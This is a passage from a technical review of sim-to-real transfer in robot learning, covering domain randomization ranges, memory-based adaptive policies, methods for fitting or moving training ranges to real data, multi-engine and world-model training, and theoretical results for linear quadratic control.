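They also made the memory much longer, up to about 18 seconds, and let it continue after a fall. During training, the robot can attempt the task repeatedly for a random length of time, then makes a final attempt. The objective is the total reward over all of these attempts, so an experiment that lowers the reward of an early attempt can still raise the total if it improves later ones. This removes the limit of pure imitation because the reward directly favors useful tests.

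The team at the robotics company Skild AI tested LocoFormer in simulation on ten commercial robots. The scores below give the distance covered toward a goal, scaled from 0 to 1. TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankle joints, was the hardest for the policy to control at first.

| Policy | Average over ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| Older recurrent network, same training | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Given the body's dimensions, short memory | 0.78 | 0.07 |
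| LocoFormer, immediately | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer, after 5 seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Specialist trained for each robot | 0.99 | 1.00 |

An average of 0.98 against 0.99 is close to the ideal of a generalist that loses almost no performance. The recurrent network also had a memory and the same training, so the result depended heavily on the type of network, not on memory alone.

The same policy also worked on several real Unitree robots. When Liu and colleagues locked one knee of a four-legged robot, it walked on the other three legs. When they locked the wheels of another, it changed from rolling to walking. The detailed comparison with specialists, however, took place only in simulation.

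Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, built information about the body into the network's design instead of leaving the policy to infer all of it. They trained one policy on 50 legged robots, including 23 humanoids and four six-legged machines, with up to 10 million body variations in a single run. The policy transferred without further training to real humanoids and four-legged robots it had not encountered. Where engineers know the body's layout, supplying it may be easier than having the policy infer it. The policy can then use memory to handle what they don't know, such as wear or a new load.

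### The cost of finding out

A policy has to act before it has identified its world, and those first actions can be dangerous. An earlier method needed four to eight minutes of walking data, but Kumar and colleagues point out that even three to five minutes may be impossible to collect on rocks, because a robot without a suitable policy would keep falling and damage itself. Their method learns from the last half second of ordinary walking, so the robot needs no separate experiments.

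A policy that identifies the world while acting can handle hazards that give some warning, such as a floor that lets a foot slide slightly before the robot falls, but it can't handle a cliff. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their blind robot would walk off one if commanded to, and that its gait is fairly conservative even on safer ground because it has to feel its way. The robot in *RMA* also sometimes fell after sudden drops on stairs. Both teams recommend adding cameras or similar sensors, which can detect some dangers before contact.

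LocoFormer's longer memory makes the problem easier to see, because the policy improves partly by falling. Falling is acceptable for a small robot on a laboratory floor, but not for a heavy one next to a person. In principle, training already accounts for both the harm and the benefit of a test, but if the reward function penalizes falls too lightly, the policy will learn to take risks that are unacceptable on the real robot.

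Engineers can also do the risky testing before deployment, while someone stands by to catch the robot. Shi describes SPI-Active, a method that chooses movements with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how precisely data can determine unknown parameters. Engineers then use the measurements for system identification and train the final policy in the corrected simulator. This leaves less for the policy to identify during deployment, but testing beforehand can't reveal a load added later or the friction of a floor the robot hasn't reached.

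For those unknowns, the robot still depends on what its policy does before any evidence arrives. In the first fraction of a second in a new world, a memory policy acts as an ordinary generalist policy, and its first step must be acceptable on both ice and carpet. Where a bad first step could do serious harm, engineers can train the memory policy for the worst case instead of the average, so that the robot starts cautiously and speeds up as it gathers evidence.

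## Whether the training range includes the real world

Even a cautious memory policy has practiced only in the worlds its designers simulated. If the real floor behaves like none of them, the policy may misinterpret its own first steps. Every other method has a similar weakness, because each depends on a prediction that the real world lies in or near the training range. What exactly has to be true differs between methods:

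- Certainty equivalence works if the real world is close enough to the single estimate for the optimized policy to tolerate the difference.
- Training for the average works if worlds like the real one have a reasonable probability in the training distribution. This is why Chen and colleagues' bound divides by ν.
- A robust MDP needs no probabilities, but its guarantee lapses if the real transition probabilities are outside the uncertainty set.
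- Training against an adversary works if the simulated attacks are at least as harmful as the simulator's errors.
- Minimax regret limits the sim-to-real gap only for worlds in the range.
- A memory policy adapts correctly if its real history resembles the histories it had in training.

A near miss may do little harm. Suppose the closest training world is a distance d from the real one, and neither V\* nor V^π changes by more than L per unit of distance. Then

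Gap(π) ≤ (maximum regret over the training range) + 2Ld

because the best policy can score at most Ld more in the real world than in that training world, and π at most Ld less. Unfortunately, L can be very large for a walking robot, since a slightly slipperier floor can turn a stride into a fall.

Every parameter's range also has to include its true value. If engineers randomize 20 parameters and each range has an independent 95 percent chance of including the true value, the chance that all 20 do is only 36 percent. Raising that to 95 percent would require a 99.7 percent chance for each range. This pushes engineers toward wide ranges, which can lower performance.

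Widening the training range helps if the real floor's friction is 0.3 and the range starts at 0.5. It may not help if no simulator setting reproduces the real world, as when the simulator leaves out the twisting of a cable.

### Widening the range as the policy improves

Engineers still set most ranges by judgment and trial and error. He and Xu, whose survey runs to November 2026, write that ranges "stay largely empirical". Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated the choice at OpenAI with a method called automatic domain randomization:

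1. Set every parameter to its calibrated value, so that each range starts with zero width.
2. In some episodes, draw all parameters from their current ranges and train the policy as usual.
3. In the other episodes, pick one parameter at random, fix it at one end of its range, draw the rest as usual, and record how many goals the policy reaches.
4. After enough results for that end of the range, average them. If the average is above an upper threshold, move the end outward by a small step. If it is below a lower threshold, move it inward.
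5. Repeat until training ends.

The policy therefore masters one world first and trains on harder ones only once it performs well enough. In simulated tests, policies that trained on a wide, fixed range from the start learned more slowly, and wider ranges slowed learning further.

After the initial calibration, this method uses no real measurements. A range stops growing where the policy starts to fail, which may be short of the real value or far beyond it. A wider final range is more likely to include the real value, but its width is not evidence of what that value is.

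Akkaya and colleagues first tested the method on OpenAI's earlier task of turning a block, with ten trials per policy on the real hand. With the same amount of training, a policy with the manual ranges from 2018 reached a median of 1 rotation, and a policy with automatic ranges reached 11.5. Nobody had retuned the manual ranges for the hand's newer hardware, which made them a weak baseline, although automation is meant to avoid that retuning. A policy trained for longer with more computing power reached 42. The team estimated that its ranges were at least twice as wide on average as the manual ones.

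### The Rubik's Cube hand

The team then used the method to train the hand to solve a Rubik's Cube. Existing software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to carry out the moves without dropping the cube. The simulated cube had 26 jointed pieces, and their shapes, friction and contact forces determined how its faces turned. The team calibrated the simulated cube only roughly and relied on randomization to cover the remaining differences from the real cube. Training lasted several months and used about 13,000 years of simulated experience.

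Each trial started from a solved cube, and the hand had to scramble it in a fixed sequence of 43 steps (26 quarter turns of a face and 17 flips of the whole cube). Scrambling it this way is as hard as solving it, and the operators did not have to set up a scrambled cube each time. Cameras tracked the cube's position and sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces, except in the last row of the table, where the cameras measured both.

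| Training | Median steps completed | Half the sequence | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual ranges, two weeks | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | 12.5 | 30% | 10% |
| Automatic ranges, months, widest | 22 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, cameras only | 10.5 | 20% | 0% |

With ten trials per row, 20 percent means two successes. Only the first two rows fairly compare manual and automatic ranges, and the difference between them is small. The later policies trained at a larger scale for much longer, and the team also changed the network and the simulator, so these policies' success can't be credited to wide ranges alone.

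Akkaya and colleagues looked for signs that their policy, which had a memory, adapted to the world it was in. In 10,000 simulated trials, the first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the team erased the policy's memory partway through, flips became slower and then sped up again. Changing the physics had the same effect, but this time the hand also failed more often just after the change. When they disabled a random joint, failures jumped and then gradually declined.

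They also trained a small network to predict, from the policy's memory, whether each simulator setting was above or below average. At the start of a trial, it did no better than chance. Within seconds it was right more than 80 percent of the time for some settings, such as the cube's size, but only 50 to 60 percent of the time for the cube's mass. This is strong evidence that the policy identifies the world it is in, but the altered physics came from the training ranges, so the result shows adaptation only within those ranges.

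The final ranges were very wide. Simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 meters per second squared, although it is about 9.8 in the laboratory. The extra width probably helps because a policy that tolerates wrong gravity also tolerates other errors with similar effects, such as a wrong mass or a weak motor. The team put a rubber glove on the real hand, tied some of its fingers together, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The hand still managed several turns and flips under each condition, although the team had not trained for any of them and did not measure success rates. A glove mainly changes friction and the shape of the fingers, and the simulator already varied friction and geometry. The gloved hand may therefore have been outside the training range, or it may have been inside the range but near one edge.

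### Concentrating on informative settings

*Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) kept the range fixed and changed how often training used each part of it. The method runs the policy in a randomized simulator and in a reference simulator with default settings. A discriminator network learns to classify which simulator produced each run. A group of sampling policies chooses the randomized settings and earns more reward when the resulting runs are easy for the discriminator to classify. Training then concentrates on settings where the policy behaves differently than in the reference simulator, which are often the settings where it struggles.

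"Active Domain Randomization" demonstrated its method with LunarLander, a simple game in which an agent lands a spacecraft. The engine's strength varied from 8 to 20, with a default of 13, and landing is impossible below 7.5. A policy trained only on the weakest engines, from 8 to 11, did better over the whole range than one trained on all strengths equally. Active domain randomization did nearly as well as this hand-picked training without prior information about which engines were hard. It sampled engine strengths almost uniformly for 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy mastered them, and finally moved to the weak ones.

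Mehta and colleagues also tested policies on settings they kept out of training. In one simulated task, an arm pushed a puck to a target. The puck stopped quickly in about three quarters of the training worlds and slid on in the rest. The test worlds had less friction and damping than any of these. Active sampling outperformed uniform sampling in all but one of the test regions. It also did better on an arm with eight randomized motor settings when the test used motors far weaker than any in training.

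This is evidence of transfer beyond the training range, because the team knew the test settings and chose them to fall outside it. However, the tests were simulated, and each one went further in a direction that already made the task harder within the range. Practice with a slightly slippery puck is likely to help with a very slippery one, but it may not help with a sticky one.

### Moving the range toward the real world

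A few real trials can tell engineers where the range should be. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, introduced a method called SimOpt that alternates between training and measurement. Each round trains a policy on the current distribution p_φ, where φ stands for the means and spreads of the simulator parameters. The team runs the policy three times on the robot and many times in simulation, then updates the distribution to

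minimize over φ: E( D(τ_ξ, τ_real) ) with ξ drawn from p_φ

Here τ_ξ and τ_real are the simulated and real sequences of observations, and D adds up the differences between them. A limit on the Kullback–Leibler divergence keeps each new distribution close to the previous one, because the policy was trained only on the previous one.

The training range does not have to include the real world at the start if it can be moved during training. In one simulated test, a robot arm had to open a drawer in a cabinet that stood 15 or 22 centimeters from where training had assumed. A fixed distribution would have needed a standard deviation of at least 10 centimeters to cover such distances, and policies trained with one that wide never learned to open the drawer. SimOpt started with a narrow distribution and moved it to the right place in three rounds for the nearer cabinet and five for the farther one.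 On real robots, a policy swung a peg on a rope into a hole in 18 of 20 trials after two rounds, and another policy opened a drawer in all 20 of its trials.

BayRn, which Muratore, Eilers and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization*, needs only a score from each real trial. Its objective has two levels:

maximize over φ: V^π(real), where π is the policy with the highest average return under p_φ

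BayRn trains a policy for each candidate φ, scores it on the robot, and fits a statistical model that predicts the scores of untested candidates. It then tries the most promising one. The objective doesn't require the simulator to resemble reality, so BayRn selects a distribution centered on the wrong mass if that distribution produces the best policy.

Muratore and colleagues trained 20 policies with each method to swing up and balance a real pendulum. Policies trained at the manufacturer's values, without randomization, failed completely. The median policy succeeded with SimOpt, BayRn and fixed random ranges, but results varied much more with fixed ranges. A narrow, well-placed range was enough for this pendulum. BayRn's final averages for the masses and lengths differed from the manufacturer's values by only 2 to 5 percent, with standard deviations of 1 to 5 percent of those averages.

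SimOpt sometimes failed on the pendulum because its errors compounded. A bad fit produced a useless policy, the policy's real runs contained little information, and the next fit was worse. BayRn avoids this problem but can't distinguish a policy that transfers badly from one whose training failed. Both methods need the robot to run unfinished policies, which may be unsafe.

### Fitting the range to recorded data

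*DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) avoids that risk by using recordings from an earlier safe policy or from a person guiding the robot by hand. It sets the simulator to each recorded state and replays the recorded actions in many worlds drawn from p_φ. It then fits a normal distribution to the predicted next states, calculates how probable the real next state is under that distribution, and adjusts φ to raise this probability over the whole recording. This penalizes distributions that are too narrow to cover some real states or so wide that they give all of them a low probability.

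In a test on a simulated one-legged hopper, DROPO recovered the masses of all four body parts almost exactly, and the spread of its estimates shrank to nearly zero. Tiboni and colleagues then made the torso 1 kilogram too light in the training simulator and did not let any method correct it, so no setting could reproduce the target. DROPO shifted the other three masses away from their true values and gave them standard deviations between 0.2 and 0.8 kilograms. Policies trained on this distribution scored almost as well as policies trained in the target world. DROID, an earlier method that converged to a single best-fitting setting, produced much worse policies.

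This test had only three training runs per method, but it shows that a training range can work without containing the true world, because errors in some parameters can substitute for an error elsewhere. But the error left out of this range was easy to replace, since one wrong mass has effects similar to those of a combination of other wrong masses. If the range left out a kind of contact, there might be no such substitute.

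The spread also helps only if the policy can react. In a test where a real robot arm hit a hockey puck toward a target, the policy chose the whole stroke in advance and could not correct it. DROPO and DROID did about equally well on this task, and both did better than randomizing over fixed ranges.

### Ranges from a language model

*DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model in place of the engineer's judgment. The model writes a reward function that includes safety terms, and an ordinary learning algorithm uses it to train a first policy. DrEureka then changes one simulator parameter at a time and records the lowest and highest values at which this policy still works. Given these limits, the language model chooses which parameters to randomize and proposes a range for each. It usually has to choose narrower ranges than the limits allow, because training on the full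 ranges worked less well.

DrEureka's policies for a four-legged robot were 34 percent faster on real ground than policies from a human-designed setup and went 20 percent farther. Another policy kept the robot balanced on a yoga ball for minutes. The language model wrote the rewards as well as the randomization ranges, so these figures do not isolate the value of the ranges. DrEureka uses no real data before the final tests, so its ranges depend on what the first policy can tolerate and on what the language model has learned about physics from text. Those ranges may be good enough for ordinary grass or pavement, but they are less likely to account for a fault in one particular robot.

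### What unlimited data would guarantee

If the range comes from recorded data, one can ask whether more data would eventually place it correctly. Fickinger and colleagues answer this for methods like DROPO, which they call offline domain randomization. They write the fit as a maximum-likelihood problem:

maximize over φ: Σ log E( P_ξ(s' | s, a) ) with ξ drawn from p_φ

The sum runs over N recorded transitions from a state s and action a to a next state s'. They prove two results about the estimate φ̂, provided that the real world is in the simulator family:

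- Weak consistency means that for any tolerance, the probability that φ̂ misses the correct answer by more than that tolerance goes to zero as N grows.
- Strong consistency means that φ̂ converges to the correct answer with probability 1, so large errors eventually stop altogether. It requires an additional assumption, that the log-likelihood of a transition never changes too sharply with φ.

Both results need transition probabilities that vary smoothly with ξ, bounded parameters, and no recorded transition whose probability in the simulator is close to zero. They also need identifiability, which means that the real transitions are predicted exactly only by a distribution concentrated entirely on the true setting. Recordings of a motionless robot violate this condition, and so do recordings in which a heavier load looks the same as weaker motors.

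Identifiability can also fail when the data depend only on a parameter's average. Suppose a push moves a box with probability ξ, and the true value is 0.8. Any distribution of ξ with an average of 0.8 predicts single pushes equally well, so no amount of single-push data can determine the distribution's spread.

With enough data, the "correct answer" is a distribution with all its probability on the true world, so the randomization disappears and the method becomes system identification. The theory therefore supports modelling one world accurately at least as much as it supports randomization.

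A small dataset does not necessarily give a wide range either. With a single recorded transition, the likelihood is highest when all the probability is on the setting that best explains it. The fitted spread mostly measures how much the settings must vary to explain the data, not how uncertain the engineers should be. A spread that stays wide as data accumulate can therefore be a sign that no single setting fits, as with the hopper's torso, although sensor noise can also keep it wide.

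The assumption that the simulator family contains the real world is the one most likely to be false. If it is false, maximum likelihood generally finds the distribution that best predicts the recorded transitions, but that distribution may predict badly in the states a new policy reaches. Fickinger and colleagues relax some of the other assumptions. For example, the transitions need not be independent if the process that generates them stays the same over time, though a robot that wears out does not meet this condition.

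### Contact, wear and delay

*Randomize, Identify, or Dream* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the example of a humanoid whose left ankle bushing has worn by 0.2 millimeters after 1,200 hours of use. If the simulator has a parameter for joint looseness, engineers can include this wear in the training range. If it doesn't, they may try to approximate the effect by varying friction or motor strength, but no constant friction value can reproduce how a loose joint behaves differently when it reverses direction than when it keeps moving.

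OpenAI's robot hand gives a rough idea of how much a machine can change. One block-turning policy reached a median of 13 rotations on it, but when Akkaya and colleagues ran the same policy a year later, in 2019, it reached only 2. They had modified the hand and the rest of the setup since the first test, so wear was not the only possible cause of the drop.

Simulators once commonly left out delay, but engineers now routinely add it as another parameter. This brings the real world back into the training range, but only for effects that somebody has noticed. A range of constant delays may still exclude a delay that rises suddenly when the robot's computer is busy.

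As He and Xu point out, forces between touching surfaces change very quickly and depend on tiny surface details that no robot's description file records. They therefore expect randomization to work less reliably for touch than for vision, but they found no controlled study that tests this.

### Training across several physics engines

Engineers can also vary the equations themselves by training in several physics engines, the programs that calculate motion and contact. Lei, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *PolySim*, trained a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid in up to three engines at once and tested it in a fourth, MuJoCo. They matched friction, masses and motor settings across engines as closely as they could, so most of the differences came from how each engine computes contact and motion. They used no ordinary randomization in these tests. The table shows how often the robot completed 14 recorded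 human movements without drifting more than half a meter from them on average.

| Trained in | Tested in IsaacGym | Tested in IsaacSim | Tested in MuJoCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsaacGym | 100% | 32.1% | 50.0% |
| IsaacSim | 14.3% | 95.7% | 3.6% |
| Genesis | 4.3% | 72.1% | 12.1% |
| IsaacSim and Genesis | 40.0% | 100% | 10.0% |
| All three | 92.9% | 100% | 56.4% |

The first three rows show how much the choice of equations matters. A policy can be nearly perfect in one engine and almost useless in another that simulates the same robot with nearly the same settings.

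The benefit of combining engines is less clear. Lei and colleagues emphasize a gain of 52.8 percentage points in MuJoCo over training in IsaacSim alone, but the gain over IsaacGym, the best single engine, was only 6.4 points. Training in IsaacSim and Genesis together did slightly worse in MuJoCo than training in Genesis alone. In IsaacGym, however, the same pair reached 40 percent, compared with 14.3 and 4.3 percent for the two engines separately. On one movement tested separately, policies trained in one engine with ordinary randomization succeeded in MuJoCo 10 percent of the time, while the policy trained in three engines succeeded every time.

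Lei and colleagues also offer a proof that a mixture of engines is closer to reality than any single engine, but they assume that some mixture of the engines' predictions is closer. If two engines predict that a foot slides 3 and 5 centimeters and it really slides 4, mixing them helps. If it really slides 7, the engine that predicts 5 is closer than any mixture. The proof also combines the engines' predictions at every step, while in training each simulated robot stays in one engine. Policies trained in several engines ran successfully on a real G1, but their training also included ordinary randomization, and the team gives no success rates or comparison.

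### Worlds produced by generative models

In 2026, some developers began replacing the physics engine with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what happens next. *Randomize, Identify, or Dream* describes NVIDIA's DreamDojo, released that February and trained on about 45,000 hours of first-person video. Given a robot's action, DreamDojo generates the next camera image without using explicit laws of motion. Its training range is whatever the videos contain, so it can include soft or messy objects that are hard to write equations for.

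In a fruit-packing test, the correlation between success rates in DreamDojo and in reality was 0.995. This makes the model very useful for comparing policies, but a high correlation does not mean that the predicted rates are right. If three policies succeed 20, 40 and 60 percent of the time in reality and 70, 80 and 90 percent in the model, the correlation is 1. Training in a world model is also a harder test than evaluation, because training pushes a policy toward behavior that exploits the model's errors to raise its score. A learned model can have such errors where it has little data, and everyday videos of people provide little data on what happens when a robot overloads its ankle motor.

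The article also reports a 17 percent improvement in real-world success when a robot used DreamDojo to rehearse before acting. As of June 2026, no laboratory outside NVIDIA had reproduced the correlation. Another NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Transfer2.5, makes images from an ordinary simulator look photographic. This widens the range of appearances, but the simulator's physics engine still determines the motion.

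### Transfer beyond the range

When a policy works on a real robot, the real world may have been inside its training range, or the policy may have worked even though the real world was outside that range. Most experiments can't distinguish these explanations because nobody measured the real parameters.

Some of the earlier experiments did test a real-world value known to be outside the training range. Jakobi's maze robot turned correctly in a corridor 2 centimeters narrower than any in its simulator. The robot with rapid motor adaptation carried 12 kilograms after training with at most 6. ANYmal crossed mud and snow after training only on rigid ground. Other robots failed, such as the one trained on flat ground that fell on a slope in nine of ten trials.

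The successes are ambiguous because a world can be outside the training range of one parameter and still behave like a world inside it. The training for the 12-kilogram load also varied motor strength, and a robot with weak motors and a moderate load moves much like one with normal motors and a heavy load. Transfer depends on whether some training world responds to the policy's actions as the real one does, in the situations the policy reaches. Parameter ranges describe this only indirectly.

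The cleanest comparison so far comes from language models that use tools. When Zhou and colleagues tested models with misleading tool information, training that left out this kind of disturbance gave a little over a third of the benefit of training that included it.

A similar experiment on a robot would do much to settle the dispute. Engineers would measure a floor's friction, say 0.6, and train some policies on a range of 0.5 to 0.9 and others on 0.7 to 1.1. Both ranges have the same width, so a difference in performance on the real floor would come mainly from whether the range includes 0.6. Testing policies trained on 0.4 to 1.2 would show whether extra width makes up for not knowing where to put the range. To test effects that no parameter represents, the engineers could fit the robot with a loose joint and compare policies trained in simulators with and without one.

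Such a study would need about 60 trials of each policy to reliably distinguish a 90 percent success rate from a 70 percent one, whereas robot experiments usually have five to twenty. It would also need to be repeated in other laboratories, since one laboratory's robot and floor are only one sample of real-world conditions. He and Xu graded 185 claims about transfer in robot learning and found none that another group had independently replicated.

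## How much performance robustness costs

A wider training range is more likely to include the real world, but it can lower the policy's performance there. The loss in a world ξ is the return of a specialist trained for that world minus the return of the generalist there:

Loss(ξ) = V^specialist(ξ) − V^generalist(ξ)

If the specialist is the best possible policy for ξ, the loss equals the generalist's regret and can't be negative. In experiments, the specialist is only the best policy that training found, so a measured loss can be negative.

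### Ignorance, the objective and imperfect training

A generalist can lose performance because it doesn't know which world it is in, because its objective favors something other than the average return, or because training failed to find the best policy for that objective. Averages over the possible worlds separate these causes. Let π_obj be the best policy for the chosen objective and π̂ the policy that training actually finds. Then

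- cost of ignorance = E( V\*(ξ) ) − max over π of E( V^π(ξ) )
- cost of the objective = max over π of E( V^π(ξ) ) − E( V^π_obj(ξ) )
- cost of imperfect training = E( V^π_obj(ξ) ) − E( V^π̂(ξ) )

These add up to the average loss against perfect specialists.

In the example of the four walking policies, an agent that knows the floor's friction averages 8 points and the best single policy averages 6, so not knowing the friction lowers the average by 2 points. Training for the average selects this best single policy, so it loses nothing more. Compared with that policy, training for the smallest maximum regret loses a third of a point, and training for the worst case loses 1 point because it selects a policy that averages 5. If worst-case training stopped too early and produced a policy that averaged 4.5, it would lose another half point, for a total loss of 3.5.

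Memory can reduce the performance lost to ignorance of the environment, but longer training can't. In the same example, the policy with memory averaged 7 points, which cut that loss from 2 points to 1.

Optimizing for the worst case lowers the average score but raises the score in some worlds. On the low-friction floor, the worst-case policy scores 5 and the policy with the best average scores 1.

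### A problem with exact answers

For a walking robot, nobody can compute the best policy, so these costs are hard to separate. Linear quadratic control, a standard problem in control theory, is simple enough that the best controller for a known system has an exact formula. Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, used it to compare certainty equivalence, domain randomization and robust control. The system's state x_t is a list of numbers, such as positions and speeds, that changes according to

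x_{t+1} = A·x_t + B·u_t + w_t

where u_t is the control input and w_t is random noise. The controller is a matrix K that sets u_t = K·x_t. Its cost C is the long-run average of a weighted sum of squares of the state and the input, so a good controller keeps the state near zero without much effort.

The engineers don't know the entries of A and B, written together as θ. They run N experiments with random inputs and fit an estimate θ̂ by least squares. They also calculate an ellipsoid around θ̂ that contains the true value θ\* with a chosen probability. The ellipsoid's width shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Each method uses these results differently:

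- Certainty equivalence picks the K with the lowest cost at θ̂.
- Domain randomization picks the K with the lowest average cost over the ellipsoid, with all its points equally likely.
- Robust control picks the K whose largest regret over the ellipsoid is smallest.

Robust control usually minimizes the worst-case cost. Fujinami and colleagues used regret instead because it simplifies the analysis, so their results are more directly relevant to minimax regret than to the robust MDPs described earlier.

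Each controller is judged by its excess cost, which is its cost in the true system minus the cost of the best controller for that system. This is the sim-to-real gap, with costs in place of returns.

### Why the excess cost falls with more data

The controller designed for θ\* has the lowest true cost, so a small estimation error e raises the cost by about ½·eᵀHe, where the matrix H contains the second derivatives of the cost. After N experiments, the covariance of the error is about FI⁻¹/N. FI is the Fisher information, which measures how precisely one experiment determines the parameters. The expected excess cost of certainty equivalence is therefore about

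tr( H · FI⁻¹ ) / 2N

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. An unknown parameter contributes a lot to this sum if errors in it are costly and the data say little about it. Ten times as many experiments reduce the excess cost to about a tenth.

The table gives the leading terms of the proven upper bounds, without constants. It also shows how the amount of data the proofs require depends on the system, omitting factors common to all the methods.

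| Method | Leading term of the excess cost | Data required grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | tr(H·FI⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹⁰ |
| Domain randomization | tr(H·FI⁻¹) / N | ‖P‖¹¹ · max(‖B‖, 1)¹⁶ |
| Robust control | d · ‖H·FI⁻¹‖ / N | the larger of ‖P‖⁴ and 1/r² |

Here d is the number of unknown parameters, and ‖P‖ is larger for systems that are harder to control. The radius r measures how far the parameters can vary while a controller designed for one setting still keeps the others stable.

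Wagenmaker and colleagues showed earlier that no method can improve on the rate tr(H·FI⁻¹)/N as data accumulate. Certainty equivalence and domain randomization both achieve this rate up to a constant factor. The leading term in the bound for robust control replaces the trace with d times the norm of H·FI⁻¹, which is at least as large and can be up to d times as large. This amounts to assuming that errors in every parameter are as harmful as errors in the worst one. For example, if H·FI⁻¹ is diagonal with entries 4, 1 and 1, its trace is 6, while d times its norm is 3 × 4 = 12.

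Domain randomization achieves this rate only if its range narrows as data arrive. For a distribution centered on θ̂ with covariance V, the bound contains

8 · tr(H·FI⁻¹) / N + 2 · tr(V·H)

With the ellipsoid, V shrinks in proportion to 1/N, as the estimation error does, so the performance lost to randomizing disappears along with the uncertainty. If the range were fixed, the term with V would stay in the bound however many experiments the engineers ran.

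### When data are scarce

The bounds apply when there is plenty of data. With little data, certainty equivalence can fail completely, as a one-dimensional example from the same paper shows. The state follows x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t + w_t, and the cost is the average of x² + 1000u². The true a is 1.05, but the estimate is 1.01. The best controller for 1.01 sets u = −0.0424x, so in the true system each step multiplies the state by 1.05 − 0.0424, or about 1.008, and both the state and the cost grow without limit.

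The other methods avoid this if their range includes the true value. For a controller u = kx and noise with a variance of 1, the long-run cost is

(1 + 1000k²) / (1 − (a + k)²)

as long as a + k lies between −1 and 1. Suppose the engineers believe that a is between 0.95 and 1.07, a range invented for this illustration. The formula gives the following controllers and costs:

| Method | k | Cost if a is 1.01 | Cost if a is 1.05 |
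|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | −0.042 | 44 | unlimited |
| Domain randomization | −0.093 | 61 | 115 |
| Robust control (smallest maximum regret) | −0.101 | 64 | 113 |
| Best controller for the true a | – | 44 | 112 |

If the estimate is exactly right, protection raises the cost by roughly 40 to 50 percent. If the true value is 1.05, both protected controllers are within 3 percent of the best possible cost, while the certainty-equivalent controller fails.

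Fujinami and colleagues prove that robust control can work with less data than their bound for certainty equivalence requires. But the data requirements in these proofs are sufficient but not necessary, and far too large to predict how much data a real system needs. In the one-dimensional example, ‖P‖ is about 112, so the factors in the table are about 10²⁰ for certainty equivalence, 10²² for domain randomization and 10⁸ for robust control.

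The proofs require even more data for domain randomization than for certainty equivalence, so the theory doesn't show that randomization helps when data are scarce. The evidence for that comes from simulations. Fujinami and colleagues ran 500 repetitions on a system with three state variables that drifts away from zero unless controlled. Domain randomization and robust control both stabilized it with fewer experiments than certainty equivalence. As data accumulated, domain randomization improved faster than robust control and eventually matched certainty equivalence. They also ran 100 repetitions on a simulated nonlinear pendulum, comparing only domain randomization and certainty equivalence. Randomization again did better with little data, and the two methods later improved at the same rate.

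Robust control's disadvantage when data is plentiful is less certain than it looks in the table. A larger upper bound doesn't prove a larger cost, and Fujinami and colleagues have no lower bound for robust control. They conjecture that the difference is real, and their simulations support that conjecture.

All these results assume that the true system is linear and that some θ describes it exactly, so the uncertainty comes only from limited data. If the simulator left out a robot's loose joint, more experiments would not eliminate the excess cost.

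### How range width affects performance

Engineers who randomize a robot simulator usually choose a fixed range of settings, and experiments show that this range can be too wide or too narrow. *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (Cha, Cha and colleagues, 2026) trained walking policies for TOCABI, a humanoid robot 1.8 meters tall and weighing about 100 kilograms. The team tested the policies in a second simulator at its best-guess settings, commanding the robot to walk forward at 0.8 meters per second.

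| Ranges | Friction and masses, relative to normal | Motor strength | Delay | Error in forward speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 0.8–1.2 | ±10% | 0–5 ms | 0.345 m/s |
| Tuned | 0.6–1.4 | ±20% | 0–10 ms | 0.201 m/s |
| Wide | 0.4–1.6 | ±30% | 0–15 ms | 0.265 m/s |

Compared with the tuned ranges, the wide ranges raised the error by about a third and the narrow ranges by about 70 percent. Sideways walking and turning barely changed. The narrow ranges did worst even though the test used normal settings, which all three ranges include. This is probably because the second simulator computes motion and contact differently, and the policy had too little practice with variation to tolerate the difference. All three policies trained with randomization, so the experiment doesn't measure how much a generalist loses compared with a specialist.

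Cha and colleagues also found that the kind of variation can matter more than its width. Their method replaces most of the randomized parameters with a small neural network that adds forces and torques to the simulated robot, depending on what the robot is doing. The network's weights are random and change every episode. In the same test, the error in forward speed was 0.134 meters per second, a third lower than with the tuned ranges. They then gave the real robot different, heavier feet and extra batteries and had it walk on a soft gym mat. All the policies they tried that were trained with ordinary randomization fell, while those trained with the new method stayed upright. The more robust policies therefore also performed better under normal conditions. One possible reason is that half of the simulated robots trained without any added torques, so the policy also had plenty of practice under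 those conditions.

A broader comparison found no simple rule for how widely to randomize. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained policies at five levels of randomization, from none to extensive. At the narrow level, masses varied from 0.85 to 1.15 times their normal values, and at the extensive level from 0.5 to 1.8 times. Friction, damping, motor strength and the lengths of body parts varied too. They tested the policies in 15 simulated worlds near the normal settings and 15 farther away.

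Narrow randomization often improved results near the normal settings, while wider ranges sometimes reduced the benefit. In worlds further from those settings, the two widest levels did not consistently beat the narrower ones, although only those two fully included the test worlds. In a task that involved spinning an object with a simulated finger, narrow randomization did very well even though every distant test world lay outside its range. So including the test world in the training range is not enough if the policy learns less from more varied worlds. The transfer tests used only the best of several training runs, so they show what each level can achieve more than what an engineer should expect from a single run.

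### Training time and the choice of algorithm

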